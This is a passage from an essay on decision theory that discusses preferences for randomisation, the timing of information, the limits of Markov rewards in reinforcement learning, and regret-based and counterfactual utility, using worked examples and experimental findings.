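so the best prize is at least as good as the lottery. Independence gives the same result without numbers. If A is at least as good as B, then mixing each of them with A shows that A is at least as good as any mixture of A and B.

*Betweenness* is a weaker requirement than independence: a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Most of the rules that violate independence still can't rank a gamble above its best prize. Rules that use the median or the worst case can't, because both are possible results of the lottery and so can't exceed the best one. With r(p) = p², Buchak's formula can rank a mixture of two gambles below both, but never above both.

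### The parent and the car

In the best-known counterexample, a parent has one car to give and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but she would rather toss a fair coin than hand it to either. If each result has utility 1, the toss has expected utility 1 too, which gives her no reason to prefer it. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, tells the same story of a mother with a single treat. A parent might want the toss even if she slightly preferred one of the children to have the treat. With utilities of 1 and 0.9, the toss has expected utility 0.95, so under expected utility theory she should give the treat to her favourite.

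She prefers the gamble because it is fairer, since the child who gets nothing had the same chance as the other. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used this kind of case to argue against the sure-thing principle for society's choices, but was willing to accept the principle for an individual's choices.

One defence of the axioms is that the parent's preference for the toss is real but very weak. *VNM expected utility theory* asks whether she would still want the toss if it carried a 2% chance that neither child got the car. If she wouldn't, the essay counts her as indifferent for the theory's purposes. But if her preferences satisfy continuity, she must accept some such risk, perhaps one in a million. The defence therefore works only if fairness comes strictly second to the car, as socks came second to survival.

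### A coin between two holidays

Suppose Mira can spend a week by the sea or a week in the mountains, and she would rather toss a coin than pick either, even if the toss costs her $5. If s and m are the utilities of the two weeks, then ½s + ½m must be greater than s and also greater than m. Adding the two inequalities gives s + m > s + m, which is impossible, so expected utility over these outcomes cannot represent her preference.

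Someone might want a gamble more than any of its prizes because she likes surprises. *Flipping a Coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker 2014) points out that people pay for surprise menus, for films whose titles the cinema keeps secret, and for boxes of whatever vegetables the farm has that week. This is a good reason to want a coin toss, but it leads to bad choices if it applies to every gamble. Suppose the thrill of not knowing is always worth a dollar to Mira. She then prefers an even chance of $100 or $99.50 to a sure $100, although the gamble can't pay more and may pay less. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker proved that a taste for gambling of this kind always leads to such choices. *VNM expected utility theory* would consider it a step backward to call someone who prefers uncertainty in itself rational. That seems too harsh if Mira enjoys the suspense, but in that case the suspense is part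 of what she gets from the gamble.

A person may also prefer a gamble because it lets her avoid blame. Dwenger and colleagues describe someone who feels responsible if her choice turns out worse than another she could have made. Suppose Mira is choosing between two places for a holiday, and exactly one of them, with equal probability, will have good weather. The holiday is worth 10 to her in good weather and 0 in bad, and she loses 2 to self-reproach if she chose the wrong place. Either choice is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4. If she lets a coin decide, she doesn't blame herself for a bad result, so the toss is worth ½ × 10 = 5. Dwenger and colleagues prove that someone who dislikes responsibility can strictly prefer a toss to either option, while someone who enjoys it never does.

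But the coin is not essential. If a travel agent booked the sea for her, Mira would have no reason to blame herself, and the holiday would again be worth 5. She prefers not having to choose, which is different from preferring a lottery to its prizes.

### Two desires in one person

A third possible reason is closer to the parent's. Mira has a desire for the sea and a desire for the mountains, and if she picks the sea, her desire for the mountains has no chance of being satisfied. This can be a good reason to toss a coin according to *geometric rationality*, a theory proposed by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

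In this theory, a person may have several non-negative utility functions. To score a lottery, she calculates its expected utility under each function and takes the geometric mean of the results, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose each of Mira's desires assigns 1 to the place it is for and 0 to the other.

| Option | Expected utility for the sea desire | Expected utility for the mountain desire | Geometric mean |
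|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The coin toss scores 0.5 and each sure option scores 0. An ordinary average of the two columns would give all three options 0.5, because averaging two utility functions produces another utility function. Multiplying ranks the coin toss higher because a product is small whenever either factor is small.

The toss can still score higher than a sure holiday when the desires are less one-sided. If each gives 0.81 to the other's favourite, a sure holiday scores √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9, and the toss scores 0.905. The desires can also differ in strength. We can represent this by giving them weights that add up to 1 and raising each expected utility to the power of its weight before multiplying. If the sea desire in the table has a weight of two thirds, the best lottery gives the sea a probability of two thirds.

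These preferences have a ranking function, the geometric mean itself, so they are complete and transitive, and they are continuous because the score changes smoothly with the probabilities. Only independence fails. Sea and mountains are equally good, but mixing each half and half with mountains gives the coin toss in one case and a sure week in the mountains in the other. Someone with a single utility function just maximises its expectation, so expected utility is a special case. (A Kelly bettor also uses a geometric mean, but she takes it over the possible amounts of wealth, so she still has a utility function.)

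Garrabrant gives the example of a couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these are the only options, they will move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like much better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. If he gets the job, they will move there. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because the plan already favored Bob by giving him a large chance of the outcome he wanted most.

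Suppose Alice's utilities are 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.4 for both Boston and California, and Bob's are 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.4 for Boston and 1 for California. The products of their utilities are 0.06 for Atlanta and 0.16 for Boston, so the couple prefer Boston. With the 80% chance of California added to both options, the Atlanta plan has expected utilities of 0.44 for Alice and 0.82 for Bob, and the Boston plan has 0.4 and 0.88. The products are now about 0.361 and 0.352, so the couple prefer the Atlanta plan, and this reversal violates independence.

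Garrabrant thinks one person can also reasonably treat her different kinds of preferences this way. Several readers were not convinced even about the couple. Garrabrant asked one critic why Bob can have preferences if a couple can't, and the critic answered that rules for combining several people's wishes don't behave like preferences. Garrabrant's question is reasonable, but it helps the case for one person only if her desires are like spouses, and they differ in an important respect. If the couple move to Boston, Alice has to live there and can take comfort in having had a fair chance, but when Mira goes to the sea, there is no second person who wanted the mountains and could take that comfort.

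Another objection was that Bob could compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than a gamble. Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for compensation. Compensation is usually easy between one person's desires. Mira could spend half the week in each place. If half a week satisfies each desire halfway, this scores 0.5, the same as the toss, without the risk. Geometric rationality therefore gives her a reason to toss a coin only when she can't divide the holiday, or when the train travel would take up too much of the week.

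A more technical problem is that the theory's rankings depend on where zero is set. In expected utility theory, adding 10 to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but here it can. If we add 10 to the sea desire's utilities, the sea still scores 0, but the mountains score √(10 × 1), or about 3.2, and the toss √(10.5 × 0.5), or about 2.3. Mira now prefers the mountains to the coin toss. When two people bargain, zero naturally represents what each of them gets if they fail to agree. It isn't clear what would happen if Mira's desires failed to agree, so it isn't clear where zero should be.

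### Do people mix on purpose?

People often answer differently when they face the same choice several times, as Tversky's students did. They may be making mistakes, their tastes may change, or they may want to randomise between the options. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to separate these explanations by asking 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same question three times in a row. The students knew that the question would be repeated and that only one randomly selected answer would count. A student who picks X twice and Y once has therefore chosen a lottery with a 2/3 chance of X and a 1/3 chance of Y. An expected utility maximiser who prefers X would pick it all three times.

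In this part of the experiment, 71% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. This happened almost exclusively when neither option was clearly better, as in a choice between an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a gamble that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. When one option was at least as likely as the other to pay at least any given amount, everyone picked it every time. In an earlier part, the students could also pay five cents to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

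Careless mistakes don't explain this well. On the harder questions, the students took a median of seven seconds to give their first answer but two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they seem to have made a plan and carried it out. Afterwards, 79% of those who had switched said they had done it on purpose. Low stakes don't explain it either, because 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology switched when one of the questions paid ten times as much. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that tastes might still change from one repetition to the next, even within seconds.

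Dwenger and colleagues found a similar pattern with shopping vouchers. In one experiment, 69 students chose twice between a €19 Starbucks voucher and a package of €14 for Starbucks and €10 for Amazon. The first choice had a 60% chance of counting and the second had a 40% chance. Between the two choices, 28% of the students switched. Another group chose only once, and 81% of them took the package, compared with 64% of the first group in their second choice. This suggests that students who chose twice tended to pick the more popular option first, when it was more likely to count, and the other one second. If the switches had come from random errors or moods, the 81% and 64% should have been about the same.

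*Flipping a coin* also examines applications to German universities. The admissions office required several ranked lists from each applicant, any of which might decide where the applicant went. By the most cautious count, 14% of applicants contradicted themselves between lists without any strategic reason. The paper estimates that at least a fifth of these ended up at a university they liked less than one they would otherwise have got. A survey of applicants in the published version (2018) indicates that the random choice was intentional, rather than a result of confusion about the complicated rules.

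Indifference doesn't explain why anyone would pay for a coin flip, though it would be a simpler explanation for switching, since someone who likes two options equally loses nothing by it. A later experiment makes it even less plausible. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that when people could mix an even chance of $20 or nothing with a sure sum, they wanted to do so, on average, for every sure sum from $5.30 to $12. Indifference can't account for that whole range, because nobody who likes money can find the same gamble exactly as good as both $5.30 and $12.

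Much of the mixing is therefore deliberate, but it may still be a mistake. About 70% of the students who said they had switched on purpose mentioned hedging or diversification. One wanted "to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Holding two different shares reduces risk because the investor owns both at once. These students would be paid for only one answer, so varying their answers could not protect them in this way.

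An experiment by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, described in Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, helps separate the mistake of false diversification from a taste for mixing. People answered each question 20 times, and only one answer would count. Many mixed between the options even when one gave strictly better odds. In another version, people learned after each answer whether it counted, and stopped when it did. This made it easier to see that they would get only one of the options. People in this version mixed much less when one option had better odds, but about as much when neither did. False diversification therefore seems to explain the plainly bad choices better than it explains the other mixing.

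Indecision is harder to rule out. Someone who finds two gambles incomparable may toss a coin because she has to do something. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original finding and could not explain it by the difficulty of the questions. People mixed more when prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of the highest and lowest prizes, favoured different options. This fits a person with two desires, but it fits equally well a person who can't compare the options. In a field experiment by Zhang and Zhong, the option of tossing a coin between two similarly appealing charities raised the donation rate by 20%, which suggests that a coin helps people who would otherwise be stuck. But when an experimenter labelled the random option "I am not sure what to choose", people took it less than 10% of the time.

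*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) gives a theory in which a person can have a stable preference for mixing gambles. She has several utility functions for money, and for each one she finds the sure sum that is as good as the gamble. She then values the gamble at the lowest of these sums. Suppose gamble X is worth $40 under one function and $30 under another, and gamble Y is worth $30 under the first and $40 under the second. She values each gamble at $30. An even mixture of them is worth something between $30 and $40 under both functions, so she values it more than either gamble. The theory also predicts that people who mix will tend to make Allais's choices, and Agranov and Ortoleva found a weak correlation of 0.22 between the two.

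However, a sure sum has the same value under every function, so a person who follows this theory never prefers a coin toss between $30 and $40 to a sure $40. She mixes gambles, as the students did, but she wouldn't want a gamble more than any of its final prizes. The idea that people mix to avoid blame also fits the evidence poorly. Early results in the 2022 overview show that people who like to mix when they can win money dislike it when they can lose money, although a bad choice between losses should be at least as easy to regret.

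The evidence is thinnest for cases like the two holidays, where the prizes are certain and nobody else is involved. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher let people choose between €7.50 for themselves, €5 each for themselves and another person, and a coin toss between the two. About a third chose the toss, but only 6% did when the options were money and a mug, both for themselves. Dwenger and colleagues offered students a €19 Amazon voucher, a €19 Starbucks voucher, or a 60–40 lottery favouring either one, and 53% took a lottery. But the vouchers had the same face value, so a student who was close to indifferent gave up almost nothing by taking the lottery, and nobody had to pay for it.

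## Can the timing of news or the pattern of one's actions matter in itself?

People who enjoy or hate suspense may care how long it lasts. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Mira gets $100 next month or nothing. The organiser can toss the coin today and tell her the result at once, or toss it next month, just before any payment. Knowing earlier wouldn't change anything she does in the meantime, but she would still rather know today.

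No utility function for money can represent this preference. Both versions have an expected utility of ½u(100) + ½u(0), so Mira would have to be indifferent between them. Her preference violates Reduction, the condition that only the overall chances matter. It violates none of the four axioms, because the two versions give the same outcomes with the same probabilities and are therefore the same lottery in the basic theory.

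It matters that she can't use the news. If she were about to choose between a cheap holiday and an expensive one, hearing about the $100 first would help her choose, and expected utility theory could explain why she wanted to know. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this planning value of early news about income from a "pure psychic preference" for early or late news.

### A separate calculation for each date

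Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, showed how to represent preferences about the timing of news. They track when each risk resolves and, as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* explains, apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to each date separately. Independence therefore holds whether the coin that decides between two options is tossed today or next month, but a person may prefer one date to the other.

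With two dates, the calculation starts from the later one. The first step is to find the expected utility of the risks that would remain after each piece of news that could arrive today. The second is to apply an increasing function φ to each of these values and average the results over today's possible news. Suppose Mira's utility for $x is √x, and φ(v) = v².

- If the organiser tosses the coin today, she will be certain of either $100, which scores 10² = 100, or nothing, which scores 0. The average is 50.
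- If he tosses it next month, she learns nothing today. The remaining risk has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which scores 5² = 25.

A sure $x scores (√x)² = x, so she values the early toss the same as a sure $50 and the late toss the same as a sure $25.

She likes early news, even partial news, because φ curves upwards. Suppose the coin has already landed and she can get a clue today that is right 80% of the time. The remaining risk has an expected utility of 8 after a good clue and 2 after a bad one, so the gamble scores ½ × 64 + ½ × 4 = 34. If φ curved downwards, she would prefer to wait. If φ were a straight line, timing would make no difference and the formula would reduce to expected utility.

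Economists often use this representation for another purpose, to separate a person's dislike of risk from her dislike of uneven spending over time. If she adds up one utility function over the years, its curvature determines both. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) explains that Kreps and Porteus's formula separates them by using φ for risk and u for time. But this separation also introduces a preference for early or late news, even if the economist doesn't intend one. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) notes that models in finance and macroeconomics often assume a preference for early news, although experiments haven't settled the matter.

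### Who wants to know early?

Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, gave people a raffle ticket with an even chance of winning $10. The experimenter rolled a die in front of them, covered it with a cup, and revealed it at the end of the session, after about half an hour of unrelated questions. In the meantime, a computer could give clues based on the result. According to the paper's online appendix, 79 people had to choose between learning the result at once and getting no early news, and about 70% chose to learn it at once. Across five studies, between 11% and 30% of people avoided the most informative option.

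People also cared which kind of partial news they got. With one clue, half of the winners learned for certain that they had won, and everyone else was left with a one-third chance of having won. With the other, half of the losers learned for certain that they had lost, and everyone else was left with a two-thirds chance. About 79% of 78 people chose the first. With Mira's functions the two clues are equally good, since ¼ × 10² + ¾ × (10/3)² and ¾ × (20/3)² are both about 33.3. Replacing φ(v) = v² with v³ makes the first clue better, so Kreps and Porteus's formula can represent this preference.

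A similar majority prefers early news when the prospect is bad, but this preference is less stable. *Beliefs and Utility* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants picked five envelopes from a set of ten, half of which held red cards. Participants who drew three or more red cards would receive 30 painful electric shocks, starting a quarter of an hour later. A large majority wanted to know the result immediately instead of twelve minutes later. Many more chose the later news when they had something to distract them while they waited. The distraction gave them a reason to delay the news, because it could keep their minds off the shocks.

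Other results are harder to reconcile with a fixed φ. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen found that people put off resolving a risk when she described it as a two-stage lottery, but hurried to resolve it when she described it as information. They paid for their preferred timing in both cases. Perhaps people want to learn a fact that already exists but don't mind waiting for a draw that hasn't happened yet. Kreps and Porteus's formula ignores this difference because it depends only on what the person will know at each date. The formula also doesn't predict the results of an experiment by Lee and a co-author, in which most people chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once. Many people clearly care about timing, but the same person may want early news in one setting and late news in another.

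### Wanting variety

A preference can also depend on how a person's actions combine. Suppose Mira chooses fish or pasta at lunch and again at dinner. She likes them equally but doesn't want the same dish twice. She has an ordinary utility function over whole days, which is 1 if the dishes differ and 0 if they don't. But she can't write this function as the sum of a utility for lunch and a utility for dinner.

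This kind of division is standard in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, often giving later ones less weight. The reward is usually "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising such a sum.

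*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with the same structure as Mira's meals. It has two states and two actions, and the aim is to take a different action in each state. Let a and b be the rewards for fish and pasta at lunch, and c and d the rewards for fish and pasta at dinner.

| Lunch | Dinner | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
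| fish | pasta | a + d | yes |
| pasta | fish | b + c | yes |
| fish | fish | a + c | no |
| pasta | pasta | b + d | no |

The totals of the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals of the other two. Suppose both acceptable plans are optimal, each with total M. Then the totals of the other two plans also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and all four plans are optimal.

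Giving dinner less weight doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor. Having the program visit the two states repeatedly doesn't help either, because if both acceptable plans are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, and so is every combination of actions. The same problem arises for someone who wants to eat the same dish twice, or for a program that should always move in the same direction across a grid, no matter which.

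A weaker test requires every acceptable plan to be better than every unacceptable one, but lets some acceptable plans be better than others. Some preferences pass only this weaker test. If Mira objected only to having pasta twice, a reward of 1 for fish and 0 for pasta would give pasta twice a total of 0 and the other three plans 1 or 2, though no reward could make those three equal and still better than pasta twice. A preference for variety fails even the weaker test, because the totals for the two varied plans have the same sum as the totals for the two repetitive plans, so the varied plans can't both be better than both repetitive ones.

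For any finite problem, we can look for suitable rewards by writing the requirements as inequalities, much as with Susan's lotteries. Abel and colleagues did this for randomly chosen sets of acceptable plans, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable plans were less alike.

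### What memory restores

Mira's problem disappears if she remembers her lunch. "Dinner after fish" and "dinner after pasta" are then two different states, so she can assign a reward of 1 to pasta in the first and to fish in the second.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works for any preferences over histories that satisfy the four axioms. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, if the empty history has utility 0. Mira gets no reward for lunch, and a reward of 1 for dinner if it is different from lunch. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened, which is more than a real program can remember. The method can also fit so many patterns of behaviour that it may not explain any of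 them.

The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues gives the condition for representing a person's preferences over lotteries of histories without memory. Such a representation assigns each step t a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so that the utility of t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h). These rewards and discount factors exist if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

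The fifth axiom is about delaying a history by putting a step t before it. Take two histories, A and B. When γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires a 50–50 gamble between "t, then A" and B to be as good as a 50–50 gamble between "t, then B" and A. Both gambles include t with probability ½ and differ only in which history it delays. For a smaller γ(t), the delayed history in each gamble has probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) instead of ½. Putting t before both histories must therefore multiply the difference in their utilities by γ(t), whatever the histories are.

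Mira violates this. Let t be fish for lunch, A pasta for dinner and B fish for dinner. If dinner is her only meal, A and B are equally good, so the difference between them is 0. After fish for lunch, she prefers pasta, and no factor can turn 0 into a positive difference. In the gambles with γ(t) = 1, she prefers an even chance of fish then pasta or a single meal of fish to an even chance of fish twice or a single meal of pasta. She would still violate the condition if she slightly preferred pasta in general but wanted fish after a pasta lunch, because the factor for that lunch would have to be negative.

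The rewards can be derived from a simpler condition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls preferences memoryless if putting the same step in front of two options never changes which is better. Suppose Mira's preferences are memoryless and satisfy the four axioms. Then the utility of "t, then h" ranks lotteries over h exactly as u(h) does. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences differ only in their zero point and unit, so the utility of "t, then h" must be r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for some number r(t) and some positive γ(t). Repeating this for each later step turns the utility of a whole history into a sum of discounted rewards. The fifth axiom limits γ(t) to at most 1 and also allows it to be 0.

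The fifth axiom is much less plausible than the other four as a requirement of rationality. A person who likes variety, or who wants to finish what she has started, doesn't seem to be making a mistake. The axiom is useful mainly because it identifies which goals a program can pursue without remembering the past.

### Caution and several aims

Many cautious people also violate the fifth axiom. Suppose someone earns 0 or 1 at each of two steps, and her utility is the square root of the total. As with Mira's meals, the rewards for earning nothing at either step and for earning 1 at both must add up to the same total as the rewards for the two ways of earning 1 once, so u(0) + u(2) = 2u(1). But 0 + √2 is less than 2, so a reward for the second step would have to depend on what she earned at the first.

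Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, any two reward functions that rank all possible histories in the same order give totals that differ only in zero point and unit. A reward for single steps therefore can't reproduce the logarithm of a total reward, or any other standard cautious utility function of it. This doesn't rule out a reward for the Kelly bettor, because each bet multiplies her wealth, so her reward for a round can be the logarithm of that round's factor, which doesn't depend on earlier rounds. Someone with the same utility function who earns a fixed wage has no such reward.

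An agent often needs to remember only a running total. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) credits Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues with a method that uses such a total, presented in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). The method allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

Some cautious rules, however, can't be represented by a reward even when the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, and ranks plans by their average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received guarantees a total of 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second plan is better, but it requires remembering the first number. Bowling and colleagues attribute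 the problem to the fifth axiom, and with memory, a reward can indeed make this plan optimal. But ranking by mean and variance also violates independence, as it did for the investor who preferred a sure 0 to a gamble that might pay 10, so even with memory no reward can match the rule's ranking of all lotteries.

Similar limits apply to an agent with several aims, such as a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate suppose that each aim has its own reward and that some rule combines these rewards to rank plans. They prove that a single reward can produce the same ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot represent giving safety strict priority, judging a plan by the aim it serves worst, or maximising one aim while keeping another above a minimum.

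Keeping the rewards separate lets them represent more preferences. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that if each plan specifies one action for each state, a list of rewards can pick out any set of acceptable plans, with degenerate exceptions. For example, Mira could count her fish dishes with one reward and her pasta dishes with another, and judge each plan by the lower total. The two varied days then score 1 and the others score 0.

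The seriousness of these limits depends on what the reward is for. If it only has to make one plan optimal, a reward of 1 for following the plan and 0 for departing from it is enough. Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all plans correctly, because a program will rarely find the best one in a complicated environment. This seems the right standard for a program that is still learning, since it must choose among imperfect plans.

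They also consider aims that concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. In a known environment, a reward can penalise every state from which the agent cannot return, but someone must first identify those states. No single reward works in every environment, because the agent may be able to return from the same state in one environment but not in another.

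### Languages for goals

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a goal described by a reward function of this kind must satisfy all five axioms, including completeness, which rules out incomparable options. They don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want researchers to know what they give up by using them and to consider other ways of describing goals.

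Abel and Ho compare these ways to languages. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and neither does a single utility. Different rewards can also represent the same goal. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself for each day she beats the previous day's time. If she doesn't penalise herself equally for getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and speed up repeatedly. If she does penalise herself equally, the extra rewards and penalties cancel, as Bowling's differences in utility do, and her original goal is unchanged.

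According to Abel and Ho, strict priorities, constraints, some attitudes to risk and rules about the order of events require a more expressive language than rewards for single steps. But a more expressive language can make planning harder. With ordinary rewards, a program can use dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. They list strict priority as a language that can express more but doesn't support this method.

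## Do the counterexamples vanish if outcomes are described more fully?

Some of the preferences described so far conflict with expected utility only because the list of outcomes leaves out something the person cares about. In Allais's first choice, someone who takes B and wins nothing has given up a sure million dollars, while someone who takes D in the second choice and wins nothing has not. If these count as two different outcomes, a utility function can fit both of the usual choices. For example, it could assign 1 to $1 million, 1.5 to $5 million, 0 to plain nothing, and −5 to nothing after giving up a sure million.

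- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.99.
- C is worth 0.11 × 1 = 0.11.
- D is worth 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

Redescribing the outcomes also works in the case of the mother with one treat. If "my son gets it in a fair draw" has utility 1 and "my son gets it because I picked him" has utility 0.9, and the same goes for her daughter, then tossing a coin has the highest expected utility.

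Amartya Sen devised two examples of *menu dependence*, in which a choice depends on what else is on offer. A guest who can have a small, medium or large slice of cake takes the medium one. When only the small and medium slices are left, she takes the small one. No fixed preference between small and medium fits both choices, but she wants the second-largest slice each time, out of politeness. In the other example, a man accepts an invitation to tea, but declines when the same host invites him for tea or cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, distinguish the two cases. The guest follows a rule of conduct, while the man learns something about his host from the longer menu. The man's choices are compatible with expected utility, since new information can change what he expects to happen if he accepts tea.

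### Regret and disappointment

In 1982 David Bell published a theory in which people anticipate regret about the option they turn down, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Suppose every $1,000 is worth 1 unit to Mira, and regret over missing out on d thousand dollars takes away d²/4 units. She faces the two common-ratio choices, and a separate draw decides each gamble.

- A sure $3,000 is worth 3 − 0.8 × ¼ = 2.8, because the other option would have paid $1,000 more with probability 0.8.
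- An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 3.2 − 0.2 × 9/4 = 2.75.
- A 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.75 − 0.05 × ¼ − 0.15 × 4, or about 0.14.
- A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9/4 = 0.35.

She takes the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, as most people do. But the second choice depends on the gambles being drawn separately. Suppose instead that a single ticket drawn from 20 decides both the 25% chance of $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000, with tickets 1 to 5 winning the $3,000 and tickets 1 to 4 winning the $4,000. The 25% chance is then worth 0.75 − 0.2 × ¼ = 0.7 and the 20% chance about 0.69, so she takes the 25% chance, as expected utility theory requires.

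Baccelli and Mongin explain that regret depends on comparing two options ticket by ticket, so a ticket on which both pay the same never affects the choice, as the sure-thing principle requires. If one draw from 100 tickets determines the payoffs in Allais's problem, regret therefore can't distinguish winning nothing with B from winning nothing with D when ticket 1 is drawn, because in both cases the other option would have paid a million.

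The difference returns if she never finds out which ticket came up. If she wins nothing with B, she knows she has given up $1 million. If she wins nothing with D, there is only one chance in 90 that C would have paid. Baccelli and Mongin still object that the usual redescription is incomplete, because a person prone to regret should also mind having missed $5 million by taking A when one of tickets 2 to 11 comes up.

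Disappointment, which compares a prize with the other prizes of the same gamble, fits Allais's choices better. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $500,000, so winning nothing is more disappointing after B. If Mira minds only shortfalls of more than $1 million, the utilities at the beginning describe her exactly. But how bad it is to win nothing on ticket 1 now depends on what B would have paid on tickets 12 to 100. If outcomes are sums of money, she still violates the sure-thing principle.

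Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, press this point with a two-stage draw. Suppose Mira hears first that the ticket is one of the first eleven, and later which one. After the first piece of news, B and D are the same gamble, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why losing should hurt more in one case than in the other, because the prizes already ruled out should no longer matter. Mira could answer that she still remembers how safe A was, but then her feelings depend on prizes she already knew she couldn't win.

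Regret can also lead to cycles, but it doesn't have to. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, show which regret function avoids them when separate draws decide the gambles. Give each prize a positive number, higher for better prizes. If Mira gets a prize numbered x and would have got one numbered y, her regret is y/x − 1, which is negative when she did better. If she chooses the option with less average regret, she chooses the lottery with the higher score, where a lottery's score is the average of its numbers divided by the average of their reciprocals. With 1 for nothing, 10 for $1 million and 15 for $5 million, A scores 100, B about 98.5, C about 2.2 and D about 2.6. So she makes Allais's choices, A over B and D over C, and her preferences are transitive because a lottery's score doesn't depend on the alternative.

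### What the other options would have given

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, define an outcome as the option a person chose together with the result that each available option would have had, so that it includes everything regret might depend on. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to lotteries over these longer descriptions, so anyone whose preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms has a utility function. If the person is also indifferent to what the rejected options would have given, the function reduces to an ordinary one.

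Preferences of this kind can violate the axioms when we count only actual results as outcomes. Koch and colleagues use the same three dice as in the example of the player who always picks the die more likely to win. If she gets a utility of 1 when her die beats the other and 0 otherwise, the die she picks always has an expected utility of 5/9 and the one she rejects has 4/9. These values don't form a cycle, because "Red instead of Green" and "Red instead of Blue" are different options. Her preferences form a cycle only if we treat both as the same option, "Red".

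This question has practical importance for doctors and statisticians. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously may count a death that a new treatment causes as worse than a death it fails to prevent. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, object to such utilities with an example in which a man must play with one of two guns. The old gun kills him with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7, independently of each other. Switching to the new gun scores ½ if it saves his life and −1 if it kills him.

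| With the old gun | With the new gun | Cases out of 42 | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 6 | ½ |
| lives | dies | 5 | −1 |
| dies | dies | 1 | 0 |

The expected score is (6 × ½ − 5)/42 = −2/42 = −1/21, so he should keep the gun that is more likely to kill him. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense and take it as a symptom of violating von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

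Koch and colleagues reply that the axioms apply to full descriptions of outcomes, and that a preference based on the same numbers can be sensible in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of the people whom a judge releases before trial would avoid a new arrest, and 6/7 would if she demanded cash bail. If the outcomes with and without bail are again independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 6 in 42 people and causes one for 5 in 42. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might well release them. This answers the charge of incoherence well. It doesn't improve the advice about the guns, but an ordinary utility function can also lead to terrible advice.

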